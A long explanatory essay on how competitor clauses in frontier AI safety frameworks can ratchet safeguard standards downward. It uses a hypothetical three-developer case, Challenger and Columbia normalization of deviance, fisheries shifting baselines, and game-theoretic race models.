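# Ratchet dynamics in AI safety thresholds: how one developer's crossing can lower the next one's bar

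## What it means for one developer's crossing to lower another's bar

Developers of the most capable AI models publish policies that promise stronger safeguards, or a halt, once a model can do certain dangerous things. Several of these policies also let a developer relax its own requirements if a competitor has already released a comparable model with weaker safeguards. A ratchet in AI safety thresholds is a sequence in which each such release lowers the standard for the next decision and the standard does not rise again. Standards can fall far this way without any developer openly abandoning its policy, as a hypothetical case shows.

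### Three releases

Alder, Birch and Cedar each train large general-purpose models, and all three have published the same promise. If a model can significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and release a known biological weapon, the company will keep it off the market until three protections are ready. These are a filter that blocks dangerous biology answers, identity checks for customers who want advanced laboratory help, and enough security to stop a well-funded criminal group from stealing the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model; anyone with a copy can run it without the company's filter). Each promise also lets the company relax its own requirement if a competitor has released an equally capable model with less protection, so long as the added risk is small.

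In January, Alder's new model reaches the safety threshold. The filter is ready, the identity checks are half finished, and the security work will take until summer. Alder calls its test results inconclusive and releases the model with only the filter in place.

Birch's model reaches the threshold in May. Birch has the filter and the security but no identity checks, which would take three months to build. The board receives a memo with the argument that anyone the checks would turn away can already go to Alder, so waiting would delay Birch's release without protecting anyone. Birch publishes a note with this reasoning, releases the model, and amends its policy to no longer require identity checks.

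By October, when Cedar is ready, two such models are on sale and neither has identity checks. Cedar had built identity checks for its own model, but customers dislike them, and it switches them off. Outside researchers have meanwhile published a way around Alder's filter. Cedar's staff reason that a tight filter would now achieve little, and they loosen theirs. When Alder plans the next year's model, its staff compare their safeguards with Cedar's.

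The wording that describes the dangerous ability is the same in October as in January. Birch and Cedar can both argue that they kept their promises, though Alder arguably broke its own. Yet a model that needed three protections in January is now released with only one of them intact.

### Frameworks, thresholds and two meanings of "crossing"

Each of these companies published a safety framework, a document that ties stated levels of dangerous ability to protective measures. METR, a research organisation that works on evaluating AI models, counted twelve companies with such documents in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve define capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development. The invented line about a science graduate follows wording that METR collected from Anthropic. OpenAI's equivalent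 depended on whether a model gives novices meaningful help beyond what the tools available in 2021 provided.

A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which the developer says it will need more protection. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, contrast it with a risk threshold, which limits the likelihood and severity of harm directly. In American aviation, for example, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds because they can test for capabilities, whereas estimates of risk are still unreliable. But ability is an imperfect proxy for risk, which also depends on how many people want to do harm, how skilled they are and how well prepared society is. A developer whose model has reached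 the threshold can therefore always argue that the model poses little danger under current conditions.

A safeguard is any measure that reduces the risk from a model, including the filter, the identity checks and the security. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its report *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes a two-step "if-then" structure. The developer first asks whether the model has an ability that could enable extreme harm. If so, the developer asks whether the safeguards make the model acceptable to release or to train further.

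"Crossing a threshold" can therefore mean two things. A model crosses when it reaches the stated ability. This is a finding about the model, and frameworks exist because their writers expect it to happen. A developer crosses when it decides to release such a model without the safeguards it promised. If Alder had waited until summer to release its model, the model would still have reached the threshold in January, but Birch would have had nothing to cite in May.

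It is not always clear whether a developer has crossed a threshold in either sense. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that some developers define a threshold by what the model can do and others by the extra harm they expect from it, so the same model can reach one company's threshold and fall short of another's. Birch could therefore sincerely believe that Alder had crossed while Alder sincerely denied it.

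### Absolute and marginal risk

Birch's memo depends on the distinction between absolute and marginal risk. Absolute risk is the total risk from one model or from all models together. Marginal risk is what a model adds to some baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists four baselines in use: human performance on a task, the state of the world at some earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model.

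The choice of baseline can change the answer a great deal. Anterola and colleagues write the expected yearly harm from one route to an attack as

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and h the harm done by a success. The harm that AI adds is the value of this product with AI minus its value at the baseline, summed over all routes. Take some invented figures. There are ten attempts a year, and each has a 1% chance of success with the tools of 2023. Either Alder's model or Birch's would raise that to 3% by itself, and the two together raise it to 3.2%. Measured against 2023, Birch's model adds 0.2 expected successes a year. Measured against a world that already contains Alder's model, it adds 0.02. The model is the same and the figure is a tenth of the size. The absolute figure, with both on sale, is 0.32.

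There is a good case for judging a new model by the risk it adds. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which discusses models whose weights anyone may download, a model adds minimal net risk if it only repeats what is already cheap and easy to get. Koessler and colleagues also favour measuring the increase in risk where AI worsens an existing danger such as cyberattacks. They add that the increase should be expressed as a number of harms rather than a percentage, since 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more from shark attacks. The Frontier Model Forum notes that fixing the baseline at one date could handicap a careful developer while others press ahead, and that threats change over time for reasons unrelated to AI.

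Alaga and Chen's *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025) raises the concern that, with a moving baseline, every model may look safe as an increment while the total risk becomes unacceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns similarly about using existing models as the baseline. Most mature safety-critical industries judge new systems against a stable baseline, according to Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). Some do compare new systems with existing ones. European transport regulation, for example, includes a principle that a new system must be at least as safe overall as those already in use. But as Williams and colleagues remark, it is hard to picture an airline persuading its regulator to accept lower safety because another airline had killed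 more passengers.

### Four signs

Four things have to be observable before a fall in standards counts as a ratchet:

1. A rival crosses a threshold without the promised safeguards, or a second developer believes that it has.
2. The second developer cites this as a reason for its own decision.
3. What the second developer requires of itself falls, either in the text of its framework or in how it applies the text.
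4. The lower level becomes the starting point for the next decision, by that developer or by another.

A developer's belief about a rival is enough to start the sequence, and such beliefs are easy to get wrong. According to Williams and colleagues, the developer must establish in turn that the rival's model has passed the capability threshold, that the model lacks equivalent safeguards, and that relaxing the developer's own safeguards would not meaningfully raise total risk. Developers struggle to measure even their own models, and a rival's published results may be incomplete or flattering. Outsiders cannot see some safeguards, because companies keep them confidential or because they do not show in the model's answers. Alder might have been monitoring accounts for suspicious biology questions all along, in which case Birch would have lowered its standard after underestimating Alder's safeguards.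 A developer may even act on a crossing that it only expects. Koessler and colleagues describe how counting rivals' future models in the baseline could lead each company to behave recklessly because it assumes that the others will.

Of the four signs, the stated reason is the one that links the two developers, and it is also the easiest to fake or hide. A company can cite a competitor to excuse a decision it had already made, or respond to a competitor without writing that down.

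Outsiders can easily see a lower requirement when a company edits its framework, as Birch did. Cedar kept its text and applied it more loosely, which outsiders would have trouble detecting. Anterola and colleagues observe that companies often test against thresholds with private evaluations that third parties cannot check. The wording of frameworks also gives companies latitude. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which reviewed twelve frameworks, found that most developers attach phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to serious steps like pausing development.

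A crossing is an exception, not a ratchet, unless it lowers the starting point for later decisions. Suppose Birch had released in May without identity checks, then finished building them in August and switched them on. The first three signs would all be there, but Cedar in October would have faced one lax competitor and one that had returned to its promise. It takes at least two decisions to see the difference, so a ratchet in its early stages looks just like a single lapse.

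These signs set a narrower test than the closest published descriptions. Williams and colleagues describe a sudden drop, in which one defector sets the baseline for the whole industry, and a gradual one, in which small increases in risk, each reasonable on its own, add up unnoticed. The Frontier Model Forum calls the gradual version "risk creep". Either could happen without any developer citing a rival as its reason.

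### Other reasons a requirement might fall

An outsider who knows only that Alder released in January and that Birch's requirement fell in May cannot tell why it fell, and the right response depends on the reason. If Birch acted because of Alder's release, then removing the exception from its policy, or fixing the baseline at 2023, might have kept the requirement in place. If Birch was going to release in May anyway, removing the exception would mostly have changed the wording of its note. If Birch had learned that its threshold was in the wrong place, holding it to the old one would have been a mistake.

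The most familiar alternative to a ratchet is a race to the bottom, in which competitors cut safety to avoid falling behind. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes one company reducing its safety testing to release sooner, which pressures the others to match it until all of them spend less on safety than they would like. This can happen without any published threshold moving. If Birch had cut its testing from six weeks to two because Alder had, that would be only a race. Developers in a race are pressured by what they would lose by releasing late, whereas in a ratchet the rival's conduct serves as an argument that less protection is *acceptable*. A developer with no fear of losing customers could still find that argument convincing. The two can occur together, and in a fast market they probably would.

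Sometimes a developer lowers a requirement because the original threshold was wrong. Suppose that in March a careful trial finds that novices using models like Birch's do no better in the laboratory than novices with a search engine. Birch raises its threshold, and its new model falls below it. The change comes soon after its rival Alder's release, but the trial would have justified it even if Alder had never existed. All twelve frameworks in METR's count provide for revision, and they should, given how little anyone knew when developers wrote the first ones. But Koessler and colleagues note that companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable in hindsight, which is a reason to fix thresholds beforehand. A correction therefore deserves more scrutiny if it arrives in the week a developer needs it to release a finished model than if it arrives a year earlier or makes the requirement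 stricter.

Alder's release may be new evidence in Birch's favor, because Birch's model adds less risk if Alder's is already on sale. But this does not show whether the threshold was in the right place. A model that can help a novice make a weapon is as dangerous in May as it was in January, and by May there are two such models.

Commercial haste is harder to rule out. Birch may have promised its investors a release in May long before Alder's model appeared, in which case the memo about Alder does not explain the decision. Experiments suggest that people do respond to rivals, at least in the laboratory. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development. Their choices depended both on what the opponent had just done and on who was ahead, and those behind were more inclined to take the unsafe option.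 This makes the two explanations hard to separate, because a developer that is behind has a motive to hurry whether or not the leader cut corners. Competition also does not always reduce safety. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that liability and the commercial value of reliable systems can work the other way, and concludes that the effects of competition have to be established in the setting at hand.

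Standards can also slip without any influence from a rival. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) describes how, each time developers deploy a generation of models without catastrophe, they widen what they regard as safe for the next. Alder could go from three safeguards to one over several releases only because nothing terrible had happened. The lower level would become the new starting point, as in a ratchet, but no competitor's crossing would have contributed to the change.

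The order of events is therefore weak evidence, since a rival's release followed by a lower requirement fits all of these explanations. Plans that Birch drew up before January would be much stronger evidence, especially if they included identity checks and a later release date. Birch's behaviour in areas where no rival had crossed would also help. If it dropped safeguards against cyberattacks that same month, Alder's biology model was probably not the cause. Outsiders seldom see such records and have to rely mainly on published frameworks and public statements. If a framework has a competitor clause, which lets the developer lower its requirements in response to a rival, outsiders still need evidence from an actual release to show that the developer used it.

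## Earlier studies of drifting safety standards, from Challenger to fisheries

After the loss of the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986, a presidential commission obtained internal records of a falling safety standard, including memos and test reports on the part that failed, and questioned the people who had approved the part. The sociologist Diane Vaughan used that archive to write *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), which made "normalization of deviance" a common term. It means that a group comes to accept repeated departures from its own standard. Studies of fisheries and industrial accidents from the 1990s describe related kinds of drift. None of this work is about competitors watching each other, so only some of it can apply to AI developers.

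### The O-rings

The shuttle's solid-fuel boosters came in segments, and each joint had two rubber O-rings to hold in the burning gas, the second as a backup for the first. The designers expected no hot gas to reach either ring. But a 1977 test showed that the joint opened slightly under pressure, when the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had calculated that it would close. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center objected in writing in 1978 and 1979, and NASA kept the design. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, traced what happened next flight by flight. Four of the flights mattered most. (Field joints connect the segments of a booster, and the nozzle joint is at its lower end.)

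| Flight | Joint temperature | Damage to the rings | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | 70°F | Primary ring in a field joint eroded by 0.053 inches | No mention in the review for the next flight |
| 41-B, February 1984 | 57°F | Primary rings in a field joint and a nozzle joint eroded by about 0.04 inches | Erosion accepted, with a calculated maximum of 0.090 inches |
| 51-C, January 1985 | 53°F | Soot passed the primary rings in two field joints; heat reached a secondary ring for the first time | Thiokol: "not desirable but is acceptable" |
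| 51-B, April 1985 | 75°F | Primary ring in a nozzle joint eroded by 0.171 inches and never sealed; the secondary ring eroded by 0.032 inches | A formal constraint on launches, then a waiver for each flight |

The original standard for the shuttle boosters' O-rings allowed no damage. After flight 41-B, it allowed up to 0.090 inches, on the grounds that a ring with 0.095 inches cut away had still sealed in the laboratory. That left a margin of about 5%. The damage on flight 51-B was then almost double the calculated maximum, because the calculation had assumed that the primary ring would seal. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, imposed a launch constraint in July 1985 and waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger's last.

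One of NASA's safety checks made the damage more common. Before each launch, technicians tested the rings for leaks with pressurised air, which could blow holes in the putty that shielded the rings. Hot gas later came through the holes. As NASA raised the test pressure on the nozzle joints from 50 to 100 and then to 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% to 88%. People at NASA and Thiokol knew about the connection but kept the higher pressure because at lower pressures the putty could hide a ring that was not sealing.

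Requirements also became stricter on paper while they loosened in practice. In December 1982 Marshall reclassified the joint as one without a reliable backup. NASA's rules required a backup, so headquarters waived the rule the following March, days before the next launch. Reviewers then kept citing the second ring as a reason to accept damage to the first.

### How a group stops seeing a deviation

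Vaughan's book describes this history as a five-step cycle. Engineers find a sign of danger, formally acknowledge it, review the evidence, and formally accept the risk, and then the shuttle flies. When it returns safely, engineers judge the next sign of danger partly against the damage from that flight. They compared each flight with the last accepted one and seldom with the original design, so they never decided whether the total departure from that design was acceptable.

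In *System Effects*, a later chapter on both shuttle disasters, Vaughan explains why the signs did not cause more alarm. They were mixed, since a flight with damage was often followed by one with less or none, and engineers concluded that their latest fix had worked. Some signs looked weak because they arose in circumstances that seemed unlikely to recur, such as the unusually cold weather before 51-C. Eventually damage was so frequent that it looked like normal operation. Senior administrators could not easily correct this, because they depended on the project's own engineers for information. After 51-C, for example, an 18-page analysis that named cold as a concern had been cut to a single chart by the time it reached the top-level review, and the chart omitted temperature.

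On a call on the evening of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest launch so far. The forecast for the next morning's launch was about 26°F. The engineer Roger Boisjoly later told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that one of the charts came word for word from an earlier briefing in Washington, where it had helped explain why flights could continue. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by the recommendation. Thiokol's team left the call for about half an hour, during which a senior manager told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to put on his "management hat". When the team returned, Thiokol supported launching.

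Lund testified that the company had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly. That night it tried instead to prove that the motor would fail, but could not. The data might have helped if the managers had included flights without damage. They looked only at flights with damage, which had occurred at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. When the Commission included all the flights, it found damaged field joints on three of the twenty flights at 66°F or above and on all four at 63°F or below. Challenger's joint was at 31°F, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven.

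### Columbia

Seventeen years later NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after a piece of insulating foam from the external fuel tank struck its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that NASA had come to accept loose foam just as it had accepted damaged O-rings. The design rules said that the tank should shed no debris apart from slight wear caused by heating, but after Columbia's first flight in 1981, more than 300 heat shield tiles had to be replaced. The board found photographs of foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions with usable images. The largest pieces came from a fitting called the left bipod ramp, which had shed foam on seven of 72 flights.

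Each time NASA had noticed foam loss from the ramp before, it had classified the loss as an anomaly, which someone had to resolve or show to be harmless before the next launch. In October 2002 another large piece came off and dented a booster. Managers rejected the classification and asked for a study instead. They let the deadline move past the next two missions, the second of which was Columbia's last. The Board compares NASA's record of past experience to an elastic waistband that stretched to hold each larger departure from the design.

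The second accident also shows that a standard restored after a disaster may not last. NASA had reorganised its safety offices and changed its launch reviews after Challenger, but the Board found that management had undone many of the improvements over time. When engineers asked for images of Columbia's wing in orbit, managers asked them to demonstrate a need for the pictures, which they could hardly do without them. As in 1986, engineers had to prove that there was a danger, though the normal practice was to require proof of safety.

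### Did the managers know?

The main dispute about Vaughan's account is whether people at NASA stopped seeing the danger or took a risk they recognised. The Rogers Commission leaned towards the second view. It concluded that NASA and Thiokol accepted growing risk apparently because they had got away with it before, and quoted one of its members, the physicist Richard Feynman, who compared the decisions to Russian roulette. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) describes starting with a similar suspicion. She chose Challenger as a case of organisational misconduct, but abandoned that hypothesis in the thirteenth month of her research, after finding that three of the most controversial apparent rule violations had followed NASA's rules. She concluded that the accident was a mistake rather than misconduct.

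NASA stopped flights for other faults, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine, which is a good argument for Vaughan's reading. Managers who simply put the schedule first would presumably have flown with those faults too. They seem to have given in to schedule pressure mainly where the danger was ambiguous and the shuttle appeared to tolerate the fault.

Yet some people saw the danger. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned Thiokol's management in writing that a failure in a field joint could kill the crew. In October a colleague, Robert Ebeling, opened a report on the slow progress of repairs with the word "HELP!" That December another engineer, Brian Russell, recommended closing the O-ring problem in the tracking system, although nobody had fixed it. When the Commission asked why, Russell answered, "Because I was asked to do it." The Commission also found that Marshall had not reported the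 launch constraint to higher levels, although NASA's procedures required it to.

The Columbia board sided with Vaughan and rejected the comparison with Russian roulette as a product of hindsight. But its support carries less weight than it seems to, because Vaughan largely wrote the chapter in question, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history volume. Gradual redefinition fits the years up to 1984 well, when engineers explained each case of damage and, on the surviving evidence, nobody demanded that flights stop. It fits the last six months less well, because by then the warnings were explicit and managers had at least been told that people might die under the standard they were applying.

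### Fish stocks and forgotten baselines

A standard can also drift without anyone deciding to accept a deviation, as the people who remember the original state retire. The fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly described this in *Anecdotes and the Shifting Baseline Syndrome of Fisheries* (1995). Each generation of fisheries scientists treats the stocks at the start of its own career as normal and measures decline from there. The next generation starts with smaller stocks and does the same. Every scientist may measure correctly and still miss most of the loss. Pauly suggested treating old anecdotes as data. For example, a colleague's grandfather had complained about bluefin tuna getting caught in mackerel nets off Denmark in the 1920s, and the tuna had since disappeared from those waters.

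Pauly did not test his idea systematically, but Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues did in *Rapidly Shifting Environmental Baselines Among Fishers of the Gulf of California* (2005). They interviewed 108 Mexican fishers from three generations, in a region where fish populations had fallen steeply over 60 years. They asked which once-plentiful species and fishing sites were now depleted, and how many Gulf grouper, a large reef fish, each person had caught on their best day. Old fishers named five times as many depleted species as young ones and four times as many depleted sites. Their best catches of grouper were up to 25 times as large.

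Some of that gap would appear even if nobody's idea of normal had changed, because older fishers have had more years to see a species decline and more days to make a record catch. They may also remember the past as better than it was. It is more telling that few of the young fishers realised large fish had ever been common, though people who had caught them still lived in the same communities.

Standards drift for different reasons in normalization of deviance and shifting baselines. NASA's engineers had the original specification on file but found reasons to accept departures from it. The young fishers had never known the earlier state, so they saw no decline to explain. Good records would therefore help the fishers more than they would have helped NASA.

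### Drift under cost pressure

Neither account does much to explain why drift usually increases danger. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen proposed a general answer in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured an organisation's way of working as a point that moves within three limits. Beyond the first, the organisation loses too much money to survive. Beyond the second, staff have more work than they can bear. The third is the boundary of safe operation, and crossing it may cause an accident.

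In Rasmussen's model, people constantly try small variations in how they do their jobs. Managers favour the cheaper variations and staff favour the easier ones, so work moves away from the limits on cost and workload and towards the safety boundary, without anyone having to choose to be unsafe. The first two limits are easy to notice because overspending shows up in the accounts and overwork shows in tired colleagues. The safety boundary is much harder to see, especially in a system with several layers of protection, where removing one layer has no visible effect as long as the others hold.

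Rasmussen's model implies that campaigns urging people to be careful will wear off if cost pressure continues. He preferred to make the boundary visible and teach people how to work close to it. NASA in the 1990s fits the model quite well. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the shuttle's budget and workforce had both shrunk by more than 40% in a decade, and that the programme was working too close to too many margins. But the model is a way of organising cases. It does not predict how fast an organisation will drift or show how near the boundary it already is, and almost any accident in a business with costs can be made to fit it afterwards.

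Rasmussen's model also extends beyond a single organisation. He discussed the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open. The people responsible for the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo and the timetable had each made reasonable savings without seeing how these would combine. One person's shortcut can be unsafe because someone else has already dropped the precautions it depends on.

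### From one organisation to several rivals

Writers on AI have borrowed mainly from Vaughan. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* looks at successive generations of models. The security researcher Johann Rehberger made a narrower case in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025), about AI agents that can read email or run code. Hostile text on a web page can hijack these agents, and Rehberger argues that companies deploy them anyway because no serious attack has happened yet. His evidence is attacks that researchers have demonstrated and warnings in the vendors' own documentation. It shows that companies ship products with known weaknesses, but not that their idea of an acceptable weakness has loosened over time. Showing such a change would take a survey like the Gulf of California one, asking staff who joined in different years what protection the same model needs.

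The shuttle history clearly shows the last two of the four signs of a ratchet, a falling requirement and a lower starting point for the next decision. The first two signs involve a rival, and NASA had no rival whose lax standards it could cite. Vaughan's work therefore makes it more plausible that a lowered standard will stay low, but leaves open whether a competitor can cause the standard to drop.

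AI developers are probably also prone to mistake a lack of disaster for evidence of safety, and they can learn even less from a year without a disaster than NASA could from a safe landing. Every launch put the O-rings under load, and NASA could recover the boosters and measure the burns to a thousandth of an inch. Suppose ten people a year try to make a biological weapon with a model's help. If each has a 1% chance of success, the probability of a year without an attack is about 90%. If the model has tripled each person's chance to 3%, that probability is still about 74%. Someone who first thought the two cases equally likely should, after a year without an attack, give the safer one a probability of only about 55%. Monitoring users could reveal failed attempts, which would be closer to the evidence from a scorched O-ring, but only on services that the developer runs and only if someone reviews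 the activity.

The habit of judging against a recent reference point also carries over to AI development. In its memo, Birch treated a market in which Alder's model was already on sale as normal, much as a young fisher takes today's catch as normal. But AI developers publish their frameworks with dates, so anyone can look up what Alder promised in January, which makes forgetting a poor explanation for the shift. A developer that measures added risk against a rival's current model has usually chosen that baseline deliberately, and may have a reasonable argument for it. Fixing the baseline at one date would address that choice more than a lapse of memory.

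The idea that people stop noticing a deviation also fits deliberate choices poorly, because someone who invokes a competitor clause has to notice, at least the first time, that the requirement is falling. The closer parallel at NASA is the waiver. Mulloy set his constraint aside flight after flight while it stayed formally in force, so it protected nobody. A competitor clause could work in much the same way, even if each use were properly documented. The launch-eve meeting suggests checking those documents for who bears the burden of proof. If a clause requires the developer to show that relaxing a safeguard adds little risk, the burden stays on the developer. Birch's board instead asked whether waiting would protect anyone, which would have required supporters of the identity checks to prove that the checks were still worth having.

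The comparison with NASA is weakest on what rivals can see of each other. NASA's engineers misread their evidence, but they could examine the damaged rings directly. The kind of information that lost detail on its way up NASA's hierarchy may never leave a competing company, so Birch could lower its standard after underestimating Alder's safeguards. None of the three theories describes drift that begins with such an error. Rasmussen's ferry example comes closest, because each decision in it depended on precautions that other people had or had not taken, though those people were not competing.

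NASA could also ground its whole fleet, as it did after each accident, and a single administrator could have done so earlier. Birch can withdraw its own model or restore its identity checks, but it has no authority over Alder or Cedar, and its customers can move to either of them the same day. So whether Birch gains anything from keeping a higher standard depends on what it expects the other two to do.

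## What game-theoretic models of AI races predict

Researchers analyse decisions like Birch's with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Most models of AI races predict that competing developers will take fewer precautions than they would all prefer. Few explain why a standard would stay low after falling, which distinguishes a ratchet from a race to the bottom.

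### The leader and the follower

The usual starting point is *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a 2013 report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute that a journal published in 2016. In its model, several teams compete to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

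Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between the teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by a gap of Δ. If the follower lets the leader win with safety s, the follower can expect s(1 − e), which is the chance that the leader's AI is safe times the value of a rival's success. To win instead, the follower has to cut its own safety to just under s − Δ. Its AI is then safe with a probability of about s − Δ, and its own success is worth 1. So the follower gains by undercutting the leader if

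s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

If the gap is 0.2, the enmity is 0.5 and the leader starts at a safety level of 0.6, letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to the follower. But the follower can win with a safety level just under 0.4, which is worth almost 0.4. It therefore cuts its safety, the leader cuts its own to get back in front, and this continues until the leader reaches 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. At that point the follower would get 0.2 whether it won or lost, so it stops. The leader wins, and the probability of disaster is 0.6. This matches Armstrong and colleagues' result for the top team, whose safety is Δ/e, or 1 if the gap is larger than the enmity.

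All of the danger in this example comes from competition. Without a rival, the leader would choose complete safety, because the only drawback of precautions in this model is lost speed. The danger also depends heavily on how close the race is. At the same level of enmity, a leader that is ahead by 0.5 or more can choose complete safety, while two teams that are exactly level take no precautions at all.

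### What the teams know, and how many there are

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the average danger when each team's capability is random and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and some maximum µ. If µ is high, ability decides the race more than risk-taking does. Their formulas give the following probabilities of disaster for a few sample values:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 5 teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 2 teams, µ = 0.5, e = 0.5 |
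|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 78% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 67% |

The race in this model is always safest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a stronger reason to cut corners. Whether it is worse for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on the other values, as the last column shows.

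More teams usually mean more danger, because the top two are likely to be closer together. But when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high, more teams mean less danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

The result about information depends partly on the extreme assumption that the smallest lead in score decides the race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) treats winning as probabilistic. Revealing capabilities then leads some rivals to relax because they learn they are far apart, and others to compete harder because they learn they are close. The race is usually more dangerous when a small lead is more likely to bring victory.

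Uncertainty about who will win can even make restraint the selfish choice. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that each choose between racing and a moratorium, where racing makes a country faster but its AI less safe. Suppose two equally capable countries value a safe win at 1, a safe loss at 0.5 and an unsafe AI at 0. If both hold to the moratorium, each wins half the time and can expect 0.75. Suppose one country could raise its chance of winning to 80% by breaking the moratorium, but its AI would then be safe only 60% of the time. It could expect 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.58, which is less than it would get by holding to the moratorium. Breaking the moratorium would benefit the country if racing reduced safety only slightly, for instance if its AI were still safe 95% of the time.

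The finding about the number of competitors has held up better. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn assume that each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Dividing the same total among more firms shifts resources towards speed, which brings powerful AI sooner and makes it more dangerous. Beyond a certain number of firms, they all race even though each expects the result to be worse than no powerful AI at all. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win.

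In this model, giving each firm more resources always speeds up development, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can make the outcome safer. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce safety in a market with few developers.

### When being careful pays

The follower in the first example cuts safety because it would lose too much by letting the leader win. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, examined what would change that calculation in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They model two companies that each either develop responsibly or cut corners, and compare the expected value of each choice given the probability p that the other company develops responsibly.

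In an example with invented payoffs, two companies each get 3 if both are responsible and 1 if both cut corners. If only one cuts corners, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. If p is the probability that the other company is responsible, a responsible company can expect 3p, and one that cuts corners can expect 4p + (1 − p), or 3p + 1. Cutting corners is better by 1 however much the companies trust each other, though both would prefer to be responsible together. If a liability law reduced the payoff for cutting corners alone from 4 to 2, cutting corners would be worth p + 1, and being responsible would be the better choice whenever p is above one half.

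Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation more likely, each represented by a number in this example: trust (p), a high value for mutual responsibility (3), a small loss from being responsible alone (0), a small gain from cutting corners alone (4), and a bad result for everyone if all cut corners (1). They think drug companies and other established industries mostly avoid a race to the bottom because regulation, liability and customers have changed these payoffs. AI companies face weaker pressures, partly because customers cannot easily judge how safe a model is and partly because much of the harm would fall on people who never bought it.

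If one company visibly loses trust in another, the other also has reason to trust it less. Alder's release in January would lower Birch's estimate of p, and Birch's release in May would lower Cedar's. Askell and colleagues do not think this decline is inevitable, because companies that deal with each other repeatedly can also build trust. But they concede that real companies may disagree about what counts as cutting corners, which makes it harder to reward restraint or punish a lapse.

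### Races with many rounds

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with many rounds. A model of a single decision cannot show whether an earlier decision affects a later one. In each round, a developer either follows safety precautions or ignores them. Unsafe developers move faster but may lose everything they have won in a setback. Over time, the simulated developers tend to imitate whichever strategy has earned more.

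The results differ between short and long races. In a short race, the final prize is close and much larger than the profits along the way. An unsafe developer moves v times as fast as a safe one but has a setback with probability r. Two unsafe developers would therefore reach the shared prize v times as quickly as two safe ones, but each would keep its share with probability 1 − r. Both would do better by being safe if v(1 − r) is less than 1, or equivalently if r is greater than 1 − 1/v.

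An unsafe developer sometimes meets a safe one and takes the whole prize. Summed over the two kinds of encounter, the unsafe strategy earns 3/2 × v(1 − r) and the safe strategy earns 1/2. Safe behaviour therefore spreads only if r, the risk of a setback, is greater than 1 − 1/(3v). At v = 1.5, developers as a group are better off safe when r is above 33%, but they become safe only when it is above 78%. Between those figures, imitation leads developers to a result that is worse for all of them, and regulation would help.

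Below 33%, ignoring precautions is better even for the group, so Han and colleagues warn that regulation could do harm. This conclusion depends on counting only the developers' payoffs, which leaves out the people most likely to die in a biological attack. When the final prize is very distant, safe strategies mostly win anyway, because a setback would cost a developer many rounds of ordinary profit.

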